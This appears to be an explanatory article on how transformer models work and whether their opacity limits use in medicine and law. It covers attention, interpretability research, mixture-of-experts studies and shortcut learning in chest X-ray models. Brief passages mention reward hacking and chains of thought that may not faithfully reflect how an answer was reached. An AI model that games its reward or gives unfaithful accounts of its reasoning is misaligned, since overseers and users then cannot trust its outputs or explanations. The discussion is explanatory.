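# Transformer models since 2017 and the claim that their opacity limits their use in medicine and law

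## What is a transformer, and what is meant by calling it uninterpretable?

A transformer is a type of neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, in layers. Each layer combines information from different positions in the sequence. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017 for machine translation. Today's large language models, including those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are transformers, and so are many systems that handle images and audio.

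Like other neural networks, a transformer combines a fixed sequence of calculations with a very large set of numbers, its parameters (or weights), which determine what the calculations produce. Engineers write the calculations, and a training program sets the parameters by adjusting them in small steps until the model's outputs come close to those in a large body of examples. Even when the finished model works very well, the people who made it usually cannot tell why it gave one output and not another. Researchers call this opacity, and they call a model interpretable to the degree that people can understand how it produces its outputs.

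Many people argue that opacity limits the use of transformers, especially in medicine and law, where mistakes are serious and people expect reasons for decisions. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of how transformers fail, describes them as largely black boxes and argues that in medicine, understanding a model's decision matters as much as its accuracy.

### One sentence through a transformer

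Suppose a language model has to continue the sentence "The patient took penicillin and developed a". *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, and the sizes below come from the smaller of its two models. The original design had one half that processed a sentence and another that produced its translation. Many later language models keep only the second half, and the steps below follow that simpler form.

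Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words usually stay whole, while a rarer word such as "penicillin" may become two or three pieces. Vaswani and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. For simplicity, each word here counts as one token, which makes seven.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of 512 numbers called an embedding. An embedding doesn't record where the token appears in the sentence, so the 2017 design adds a second vector of 512 numbers, calculated from the position with sine and cosine functions. The result is one vector for each of the seven tokens.

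At this point the vector for the final "a" carries information about the word "a" and its place in line, which is little help in guessing what the patient developed. Attention brings in the rest of the sentence. The model multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices (tables of parameters) to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. A rough comparison is a search through a filing cabinet, where the query is what someone is looking for, the key is the label on a folder and the value is what the folder contains. The better a query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value goes into the result. The formula is:

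Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values, with one row for each position. The raised T means that K's rows are turned into columns, so QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key (the sum of the products of their matching entries). Seven positions give 49 of these scores. dₖ is the number of entries in a query or key, which is 64 in the 2017 model, so √dₖ is 8. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total for its row, which gives positive shares that add up to 1 (*On Dimension-Free Transformer*, 2025). Multiplying by V adds up the value vectors, weighted by those shares.

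Suppose, for example, that the query at the final "a" is compared with only three keys, those of "penicillin", "developed" and "took", and the dot products are 16, 8 and 0. Dividing by 8 gives scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to those powers gives about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives the attention weights, about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three value vectors begin with 1, 0 and −1, the blended vector begins with 0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × 0 + 0.09 × (−1), or 0.58. The same calculation, with the same weights, gives the other 63 entries.

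Without the division by √dₖ, the raw scores of 16, 8 and 0 would give "penicillin" more than 99.9% of the total. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such lopsided shares stall training, because small changes to the parameters then make almost no difference to the output. Their design also sets the score of any later word to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a share of zero, so "Patient" can draw on "The" but not on "penicillin". Each layer runs eight of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, and so its own set of weights.

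After attention comes the feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The vector x at one position has 512 entries. The matrix W₁ expands it to 2,048, the "max" step replaces every negative number with zero, and W₂ shrinks the result back to 512. b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants that training also sets. Without the zeroing step, the two multiplications would be equivalent to one, and the layer could do much less. W₁ and W₂ together hold about 2.1 million parameters, twice as many as the attention heads beside them.

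Attention and the feed-forward layer each add their result to the vector at a position rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company Anthropic, calls this running total the residual stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step, layer normalisation, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. All communication between layers goes through it. The vector at the final "a" starts out as little more than an entry from a table. The heads then add information from "patient" and "penicillin", and the feed-forward layers add what they compute from it.

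After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score for each of the 37,000 tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. "Rash" might get 0.6 and "fever" 0.1, with the remaining 0.3 spread across the other tokens. The software picks a token, adds it to the sentence and runs the whole calculation again to get the next one. Later models have changed many of these parts but kept the overall structure.

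### Why the numbers do not explain the output

A transformer is transparent in the sense that anyone who has its parameters can print every number in this calculation, including the 0.67. But the printout doesn't contain a reason that a doctor would recognise, such as "penicillin often causes rashes in people who are allergic to it".

One obstacle to interpreting a transformer is that the numbers in its residual stream have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, adjust the matrices that touch it to match, and get a model with different numbers inside but identical behaviour. In the same way, rotating the grid lines on a map changes every town's coordinates without moving any town. The question of what the 212th number in the vector stands for may therefore have no answer. When researchers can find meaning, it tends to lie in combinations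 of numbers.

Those combinations are hard to find because a great deal of information has to share the same space in the residual stream, an arrangement researchers call superposition. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the feed-forward layers have already produced 100 times as many values as the residual stream has entries.

Transformers also do a large amount of arithmetic. The smaller 2017 model, which is tiny by current standards, has 65 million parameters. A person doing one multiplication a second without sleeping would need about two years to use each parameter once.

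The simplest transformer that Elhage and colleagues fully explain has no layers. It can only predict the next token from the present one, so training turns it into a table of word pairs, in which "Obama" is a likely successor to "Barack". They could also work out much of what happens in models with one or two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. GPT-3, their example of a large modern transformer, has 96 layers of each kind, and they wrote in 2021 that they were still a very long way from fully reverse engineering models of realistic size. They compare the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, although nobody ever wrote source code for the computation a transformer learns.

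Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, contrasts language models with ordinary software in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Borrowing a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, he writes that such systems are "grown more than they are built". A food delivery app lets users tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody programmed its choice of one word over another.

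### Kinds of opacity and kinds of transparency

People who complain of a "black box" may mean something other than the scale of the computation. Burrell's 2016 article on how machine-learning systems "think", outlined in Virginia Tech's *Reading Group Summary* (2019), distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or government keeps a system's workings to itself. The second is the reader's lack of training, since reading code is a specialised skill. The third is the scale and mathematical character of the system. Burrell was writing about machine learning in general, including spam filters and credit scoring, but the distinction fits transformers well.

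The three kinds of opacity call for different remedies. Publishing the parameters would end the secrecy, and a course in machine learning would help a reader who lacks the training. An expert with the full parameters would still face the problem of scale. A doctor who uses a commercial chatbot faces all three at once, so it helps to identify which one a particular complaint concerns. If a hospital cannot find out what data a vendor used, for example, a contract could solve the problem.

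Transparency, the opposite of opacity, comes in several kinds too. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and proposed three senses:

- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. A branch in a decision tree might read "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".
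- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, for example that it will settle on a single solution.

A transformer falls far short of simulatability. It does slightly better on decomposability because its inputs are ordinary words or image patches, but its individual parameters have no meaning on their own. On algorithmic transparency, Lipton observed that nobody could guarantee in advance that the training methods for deep neural networks would work on a new problem.

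Simple models can also be hard to interpret. Lipton notes that a decision tree can grow too deep for anyone to follow, and that a linear model (one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results) becomes hard to read when its inputs are themselves complicated calculations. Even a readable weight can mislead: in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity, since the people most at risk may also be the most likely to get the vaccine.

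Definitions still vary between papers. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps Lipton's three terms but calls a model algorithmically transparent if the mathematical process from input to output can be examined. A transformer with published parameters arguably meets this definition, though it does not meet Lipton's. Claims about whether transformers are transparent therefore need to include the definition used.

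Lipton also notes that humans have none of these three kinds of transparency, which matters for medicine and law. Nobody can simulate a surgeon's brain, for example. People instead give post-hoc explanations, which they produce after the decision, perhaps by a different mental process from the one that led to it. These explanations can be useful, but they can also be false. In Lipton's example, praise for a college applicant's "leadership" has sometimes covered for racial or gender discrimination in admissions.

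### Faithful and plausible explanations

Models can also have post-hoc explanations. A separate program may highlight the words that seem to have mattered, or the model itself may write a paragraph of reasons. Researchers judge these explanations using a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged their field to adopt in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output.

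An explanation of a model's prediction can easily be persuasive without being accurate. A program trained on explanations that people wrote will learn to sound like a person giving reasons, but nothing in that training ties what it writes to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation, because he or she now believes something false about how the model made the prediction.

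Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions does not show whether they are faithful to what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would be false as an account of what the model did. Asking people to rate explanations does not work either, since a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model.

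Tests of faithfulness therefore have to involve the model. In a common test called erasure, researchers delete the words that an explanation ranks as most important and see whether the output changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the general requirement that a check must be able to refute the explanation.

No explanation will pass every such test, because an explanation short enough to read leaves things out and will depart from what the model did for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that researchers should ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input, rather than simply whether it is faithful. Computer scientists cannot decide alone how faithful an explanation must be for a diagnosis or a sentencing decision.

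### The argument from opacity

Amodei's essay contains one of the clearest statements of the view that opacity limits use. He writes that AI systems are "simply not used" in many high-stakes financial or safety-critical settings, and gives a reason. Set out in steps, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Nobody can say, at a specific level, why a generative AI system makes the choices it makes.
2. Without that knowledge, nobody can fully set limits on the system's behaviour, and so nobody can bound its errors.
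3. In some kinds of work, a small number of errors can do great harm.
4. People will not use a system with unbounded errors for work of that kind.

The conclusion needs the last step, which is not in the essay. The argument depends mostly on the link between understanding a system and bounding its errors. Amodei expects better interpretability to narrow the range of possible mistakes. In the passage, he does not address whether anything else, such as extensive testing or a human check on each output, could do the same.

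He also writes that for some uses, the fact that nobody can see inside the models is "literally a legal blocker". His example is mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. On this view, even a model that judged every application correctly would be unusable if the lender could not give the reasons.

Amodei is a well-placed observer and may be right, but he asserts his claim without naming a statute or giving figures on where AI is or isn't in use. He also openly acknowledges a commercial interest, since Anthropic hopes that interpretability will give it an advantage in industries that especially value explanations. The passage mentions neither hospitals nor courts, though others, including Mondal and Jagtap, have extended the worry to medicine.

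The argument contains three claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first is that some law forbids opaque systems or demands an explanation they cannot supply. Statutes and court decisions can settle that. The second is that hospitals, banks and law firms avoid these systems because they cannot see inside them. Proving this requires evidence of their reasons, since cost or poor accuracy could also explain a low rate of use.

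The remaining claim is that people cannot in good conscience rely on opaque systems for grave decisions, even where the law allows it and everybody else does. Amodei comes close to this when he calls it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work", though he has much more powerful future systems in mind. If the claim rests on the danger of hidden errors, evidence about errors can strengthen or weaken it. But it can also rest on what decision-makers owe the people they decide about. Lipton, discussing then-new European rules, wrote that a useful explanation would have to make claims that someone could show to be false, and give the person affected a way to contest them and have the decision changed. A patient or a defendant might want that even from a system that was almost never wrong.

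## How have transformers changed since 2017?

The larger of the two translation models that Vaswani and colleagues built in 2017 had 213 million parameters and took three and a half days to train on eight graphics processors. It scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a program's output matches human translations, when translating from English to German. That was more than two points better than any earlier system.

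Before the transformer, the leading translation programs were mostly recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. A transformer can process all the words of a training sentence at once, and attention connects any two of them directly. Vaswani and colleagues thought this might also make models easier to interpret. They plotted the attention weights for a few sentences and found attention heads that seemed to follow the grammar, including two that apparently linked "its" to the word it referred to. In a recurrent network, that link would be mixed in with everything else in the summary. There was therefore reason to think transformers were more transparent than the models they replaced, although researchers dispute how much attention weights explain.

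### Larger models with less specific training

In 2018, Google's BERT kept the half of the translation design that processes a text, and OpenAI's first GPT kept the half that produces one. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (Guruprakash and Krithika, 2026) describes how their training differed. BERT filled in hidden tokens, about 15% of each text, using the words on both sides, while GPT predicted each token from the earlier ones alone. Engineers then adapted either model to a particular task with a smaller set of labelled examples. BERT came in two sizes, with 110 million and 340 million parameters.

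This two-stage training made models more useful but somewhat harder to understand. The 2017 model learned to translate from example translations alone, whereas BERT learned from general text before it was trained on a specific task. Nobody selected what BERT picked up from that text about, for example, diseases or men and women, so someone who studies only the labelled examples misses most of what shaped the model. However, BERT's outputs were usually labels or scores, which people could easily compare with the correct answers.

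The first medical and legal transformers belonged to the BERT family. Researchers trained ClinicalBERT on hospital notes and Legal-BERT on legislation, court cases and contracts. Med-BERT used diagnosis codes from patients' records instead of words. Guruprakash and Krithika note that older specialised models can still do well on narrow benchmarks, but most newer models follow GPT's design.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Earlier that year, researchers at OpenAI had reported that a language model's average error falls predictably as the model grows, provided it has enough training data and computing power. This "scaling law" has the form L = (c/N)^α, where L is the error, N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times as many parameters would cut the error by about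 21%. The law predicts only the average error, not which skills a larger model will gain or which mistakes it will make.

GPT-3 could also perform a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters, so its behaviour now depended partly on what the user typed. Guruprakash and Krithika point out that such a model's output depends on the wording of the prompt, the order of the examples and the random numbers used to pick tokens. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on different runs, and anyone explaining an answer later needs a record of the prompt as well as the model.

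In the same year, researchers at Google showed that the design also works well on images. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and treats each one as a token. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. The model multiplies the pixel values in each patch by a matrix to get a vector, and the later steps are much the same as for text. A person can look up what a word means, but a patch of a chest X-ray might contain the edge of a rib and part of a blood vessel, a combination that has no name. A vision transformer is therefore less decomposable, in Lipton's sense, than a language model.

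### Human feedback, reasoning and tools

GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, which is not the same as following instructions. Training on human feedback narrowed this gap without changing the architecture. As Guruprakash and Krithika describe it, people compare pairs of outputs and say which is better. Engineers use these judgements to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any output a score. They then adjust the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

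reward − β × divergence

The divergence measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from their starting point, and β sets the penalty for moving. OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022), a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on human examples and rankings. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

Human feedback adds another step to any explanation of a model's behaviour. An answer now depends partly on the reward model, which is itself opaque, and on the preferences of the annotators who compared answers. A chatbot may reassure a patient because of the patient's symptoms or because the annotators liked reassuring answers. A model can also learn to produce outputs that score highly without being good, which researchers call reward hacking.

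From 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, developers trained models to write a long chain of thought before answering. Each token of this reasoning requires another pass through the network, and later passes can draw on everything written so far. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 31.7% of problems from a February 2026 mathematics competition without extended reasoning and 95.2% with the longest reasoning. A chain of thought may not report what actually caused the answer, although it looks much more like a reason than a table of attention weights does.

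Many models can now also use tools. The model writes a request, such as a search query or computer code, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model is processing. In DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, the reasoning mode can run several searches before it answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 37.7% without tools and 48.2% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions.

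Tools make some parts of an answer easier to check. A lawyer can open the judgment that a search returned and compare it with the model's summary. But the answer then depends on the search engine too, and Guruprakash and Krithika warn that a model given the wrong passage will quote it. The same question may also produce different search results a month later.

### Changes inside the layers

Engineers have also replaced many parts of the 2017 design, mostly to save memory and computing time on long texts.

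One change is in how transformers represent word order. The original transformer added a position vector to each token's embedding. Most recent language models instead use rotary position encoding, which leaves the embeddings alone and rotates the queries and keys. Suppose two entries of a query are the coordinates of an arrow on a page. The model turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position, and does the same with the key. At 10 degrees per position, a query at position 7 turns by 70 degrees and a key at position 4 turns by 40, which changes the angle between them by 30 degrees. At positions 107 and 104, the change is again 30 degrees. The dot product depends on the angle between the arrows, so position affects the attention score only through the distance between the tokens. Real models rotate many pairs of entries, each at its own speed. Rotary encoding is slightly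 easier to interpret than the old method because the vector that enters the first layer represents only the token.

Other changes reduce the memory that attention needs. To produce each new token, a language model uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so software stores them in a KV cache. The smaller 2017 model had eight heads, each with a 64-number key and a 64-number value per token, so the cache would need 1,024 numbers for every token in every layer. Later designs let groups of heads, or all of them, share one set of keys and values. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single vector of 512 numbers serves as both the key and the value for 128 heads.

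*DeepSeek-V4* also describes two ways of compressing the cache along the length of the text, which alternate from layer to layer. In "compressed sparse attention", the model blends the entries of neighbouring tokens, leaving one for every four tokens. A small scoring network then selects 1,024 of these entries for each query to use. In "heavily compressed attention", each block of 128 tokens becomes one entry, and the query uses all the entries. The first method reduces a text of one million tokens to 250,000 entries, and the second reduces it to about 7,800. Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek says the resulting cache is about 2% of the size that a common design would need for a text of that length.

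Compression makes attention weights much less informative. In the 2017 model, a weight of 0.67 belonged to one token, such as "penicillin". In a heavily compressed layer, it could belong to a block of 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, and nobody could tell from the weight whether "penicillin" or another word in the block had mattered. In DeepSeek's design, a head can also leave part of the total unassigned, so the weights don't have to add up to 1.

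Hybrid models replace some of the attention layers with linear or recurrent ones. Linear attention leaves out the softmax step, which allows the model to do the multiplications in a different order and keep a running total:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜᵀvₜ

output at t = qₜSₜ

Here qₜ, kₜ and vₜ are the query, key and value at position t, and S is a table of fixed size. If each key and value has 64 entries, S holds 4,096 numbers whether the text has ten tokens or ten million. Such a small table cannot hold every detail of a long document, so hybrids keep some layers of ordinary attention. For interpretability, linear layers are partly a return to the recurrent network's running summary. A linear layer adds the contributions of all earlier tokens together in S and does not produce a list of shares for a person to inspect. Researchers can still recalculate what each token contributed, but this takes extra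 work and requires the original text.

DeepSeek also changed the residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues could treat as the sum of what each layer added. DeepSeek-V4 has four parallel streams and mixes them between layers in proportions that depend on the input. A layer's contribution is still present at the end, but its weight can differ from one text to the next. DeepSeek calls the architecture "relatively complex" and says it kept many components to reduce risk, but hopes to simplify the design in future versions.

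### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A router, which is usually just a matrix of parameters, gives each expert a score for the current token. The model runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x)

Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is its weight, which is zero for any expert the router did not select. Mixtral, released by the French company Mistral AI in December 2023, has 47 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token. In each of its layers, the router selects six of 384 experts, and one additional expert processes every token. A person doing one multiplication a second would need more than 1,500 years to use each of those 49 billion parameters once.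 *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a newer model that uses 8 billion parameters for each token while it reads the prompt and 16 billion while it writes.

If each expert in a mixture-of-experts model handled one subject, such as medicine or law, as the name suggests, a record of which experts the model used would be a useful, if crude, explanation. In theory, mixtures should also be easier to understand because each expert processes only some of the tokens and has less need to pack many concepts into the same numbers. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found this effect in small artificial networks but left open whether it would appear in large transformers.

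In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) trained simple classifiers on 12 language models to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code, from the activity of a few neurons (individual entries in the middle of a feed-forward layer). One neuron was often enough in mixture-of-experts models, while the classifiers tended to need several in ordinary models, which use all their parameters for every token. The difference was largest for mixtures that used only a small fraction of their experts at a time. The method probably overstates the mixtures' advantage somewhat, because Herbst and colleagues searched every expert for the best result and tested that expert only on tokens the router had already sent to it. They concluded that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than covering whole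 subjects.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) are more sceptical in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. They point out that a router only multiplies a token's vector by a matrix, so tokens with similar vectors must go to similar experts. To explain the routing, researchers would therefore have to explain how the model arranges its vectors, which they do not yet understand well. The patterns Wang and colleagues observed were often puzzling. When different models answered the same mathematics question, their expert use overlapped by about 60%, no more than when they answered entirely different questions. In deeper layers, texts on unrelated subjects could activate almost the same experts.

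Another possibility is that each expert has several unrelated specialities. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose parameters are public. For each expert, they found the 20 features (directions in the model's activity that correspond to concepts) that best predicted when the router would select it, and grouped them by meaning. An expert with one subject would have all 20 in one group. The average was 11.3 groups, compared with about 16.6 expected from random assignment. Lasy and colleagues suggest that this arrangement is efficient because unrelated subjects rarely appear together and so seldom interfere with each other. They also used these features to write descriptions of the experts, and tested how well another language model could predict the routing from them. These descriptions scored 0.49, compared with 0.30 for descriptions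 based on the tokens each expert received.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They measured which neurons contributed most when six models processed text on medicine, mathematics and other subjects. Two samples from the same subject shared 58–74% of their most important neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different subjects. But those neurons were spread across experts that also served other subjects, so an expert can receive more medical text than average without specializing in medicine.

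Mixture-of-experts models may well be easier for specialists to study than ordinary models of the same size. But the routing record is of little use to doctors or judges, because it shows which parts of the model were active, and those parts don't correspond to subjects or reasons they would recognise.

### Closed weights and changing models

All four of these studies of large models used models whose parameters anyone can download. Many of the strongest models are available only as hosted services, where users send text to the company's computers and get text back. According to Guruprakash and Krithika's list of the main model families, as of 2024 the developers of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 had kept their models' parameters private and had not disclosed even how many there were, while Meta, Mistral AI and DeepSeek had released theirs. DeepSeek estimates from reasoning tests that its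 own open model trails the best models by about three to six months.

Closed weights are an example of what Burrell called secrecy. Unless the company gives them access, outside researchers cannot examine a closed model's features or trace its calculations, however good their methods become. They can only study its inputs and outputs.

A company can also update or withdraw the model behind a hosted service, and a hospital that tested the old version on its own patients may then have to repeat its tests. Courts face a similar problem if a dispute depends on what a model produced on a particular day, since an expert witness cannot rerun a closed model that no longer exists.

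Companies also replace open models quickly, but users of these models have more options. Mistral AI announced Mistral Large 3 on 2 December 2025 in *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) and released its 675 billion parameters under a licence that lets anyone use them. The company's documentation page, *Mistral Large 3* (2025), marks the model as deprecated, with a date of 31 October 2026, less than eleven months after the release, and directs users to Mistral Large 4. A hospital that had downloaded Large 3 could keep running the version it had tested.

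Doing so is not easy, however. Even at four bits per parameter, a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fill 800 gigabytes. Getting the same output twice also takes work, and DeepSeek wrote software to make its model's calculations repeatable down to the last bit. Many hospitals and courts would probably need to pay someone else to run such a model, but they could at least require in the contract that the model not change.

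| Date | Change | Scale | Effect on interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Attention replaces recurrence | 65 million and 213 million parameters | Easier: weights connect individual tokens |
| 2018 | BERT and GPT learn from general text before a specific task | BERT: 110 million and 340 million | Harder: labelled examples show only part of what shaped the model |
| 2020 | GPT-3 takes new tasks from its prompt | 175 billion | Harder: output depends on wording and examples |
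| 2020 | Vision transformers | 196 tokens for a 224 × 224 image | Harder: patches have no meaning of their own |
| 2022 | Human feedback | InstructGPT: 1.3 billion | Harder: an opaque reward model shapes behaviour |
| From 2023 | Large open mixtures of experts | Mixtral: 47 billion, 13 billion active; DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active | Disputed: neurons may be clearer, but experts do not match subjects |
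| From 2024 | Long reasoning and tool use | Many passes through the network per answer | Mixed: more text and sources to check, but the reasoning may not be faithful |
| 2026 | Compressed attention in DeepSeek-V4 | Texts of up to 1 million tokens | Harder: one weight can cover 128 tokens |
| Ongoing | Closed, hosted models | Often undisclosed | Harder: outsiders cannot inspect the model or keep a fixed version |

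## Has opacity kept transformers out of medicine?

If Amodei is right, hospitals should be wary of transformers, because no one can set limits on errors they can't foresee. Medical AI has already made well-documented errors of this kind. In the best-known cases, a model relied on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Those models were convolutional neural networks, an older design that slides small filters across an image and has no attention layers. The cases show that opacity can hide such faults, but showing that transformers share them requires separate evidence.

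### Shortcuts in chest X-ray models

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia, then tested them on new X-rays from the same hospitals and on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Researchers call the second test external validation.

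The results are in AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. A network trained on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Oddly, it also scored lower on each hospital's images separately, with 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

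The likely explanation is that the network could tell the hospitals apart. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH, so a model can improve its score on the combined images by recognising which came from Mount Sinai, without using the appearance of the lungs. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861. A network they trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images.

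They then built artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. When pneumonia was equally common in both halves, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. When pneumonia was about ten times as common in one half as in the other, the model's score at the training hospitals went up, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. However, models trained on just one hospital did about as well in Indiana as at that hospital, although those estimates are imprecise because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

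COVID-19 created an extreme version of the same problem. Many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained convolutional networks on data of this kind, with 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients collected from scientific papers and websites, and NIH images as the uninfected cases. The networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

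To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influence the output. The maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the corners and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The team then swapped these letters between X-rays of an infected and an uninfected patient. In the uninfected patient's image, the new letter multiplied the model's estimated odds of COVID-19 by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had a much smaller effect.

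In both studies, the error came from how the developers had assembled the training data, and opacity only hid it. DeGrave and colleagues also tried a smaller network and a simple statistical model that used a network's outputs, and neither did any better in the new hospitals. Transformers trained on the same data could presumably learn the same shortcuts.

The researchers found these shortcuts without fully understanding the networks, by testing them elsewhere and altering the images. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that a test in another hospital can miss some shortcuts. For example, a network can work out a patient's sex from an X-ray in almost any hospital. If more men than women have the disease in both hospitals, a model that relies on sex will seem to work in both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that developers should be required to use explanation methods before a model reaches patients.

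### Shortcuts in medical transformers

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for a similar shortcut inside a vision transformer with 144 attention heads. One head often attended to the top left corner of chest X-rays, where hospitals tend to print labels. It gave the corner more than twice as much weight as the centre in 123 of 200 X-rays. In one case, a single patch with lettering, out of 196 patches in the image, received 35% of the head's attention.

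The researchers then used software to paint over the lettering in the corner with realistic tissue. In the 123 affected images, the head's attention to the lungs rose by an average of 52%, while in the others it hardly changed, so the lettering had clearly drawn the head's attention. After further training on chest X-rays, the pattern remained in 121 of the 123 images.

However, the lettering is a shortcut only if it also affects the diagnosis. Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the head in a version of the model that sorted X-rays into five categories, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. Only ten of the 200 predictions changed, and they changed about as often in the unaffected images as in the affected ones. Switching off two other suspicious heads as well changed about 10% of predictions, again with no significant difference between the groups.

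Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the model must carry the same information, so tests of its outputs cannot detect the shortcut. That is possible, but the simpler explanation that the classifier doesn't use the lettering fits the results equally well. The painting experiment measured attention, not diagnoses. The head also favoured the corner in a model trained only on ordinary photographs, which had had no chance to learn which hospital's lettering goes with which disease. A more direct test would be to swap the lettering and check whether the diagnosis changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

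Stronger evidence comes from pathology, where doctors diagnose diseases such as cancer from thin slices of tissue. Developers build foundation models, large models that are trained on millions of images and that others can adapt to many tasks. The model turns each small patch of an image into a list of numbers, and a simpler classifier uses those numbers to make the diagnosis. Many of these models are vision transformers. The survey *A new era in computational pathology* lists UNI, Phikon and CONCH among them.

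Every laboratory cuts, stains and scans tissue slightly differently. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, tested 20 foundation models on tissue from 34 medical centres and found that these differences affected every model. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, reports that the hospital an image patch came from could be identified with 88–98% accuracy from the numbers the models produced for it. In one example, a model had come to associate one hospital with healthy tissue, and it confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal.

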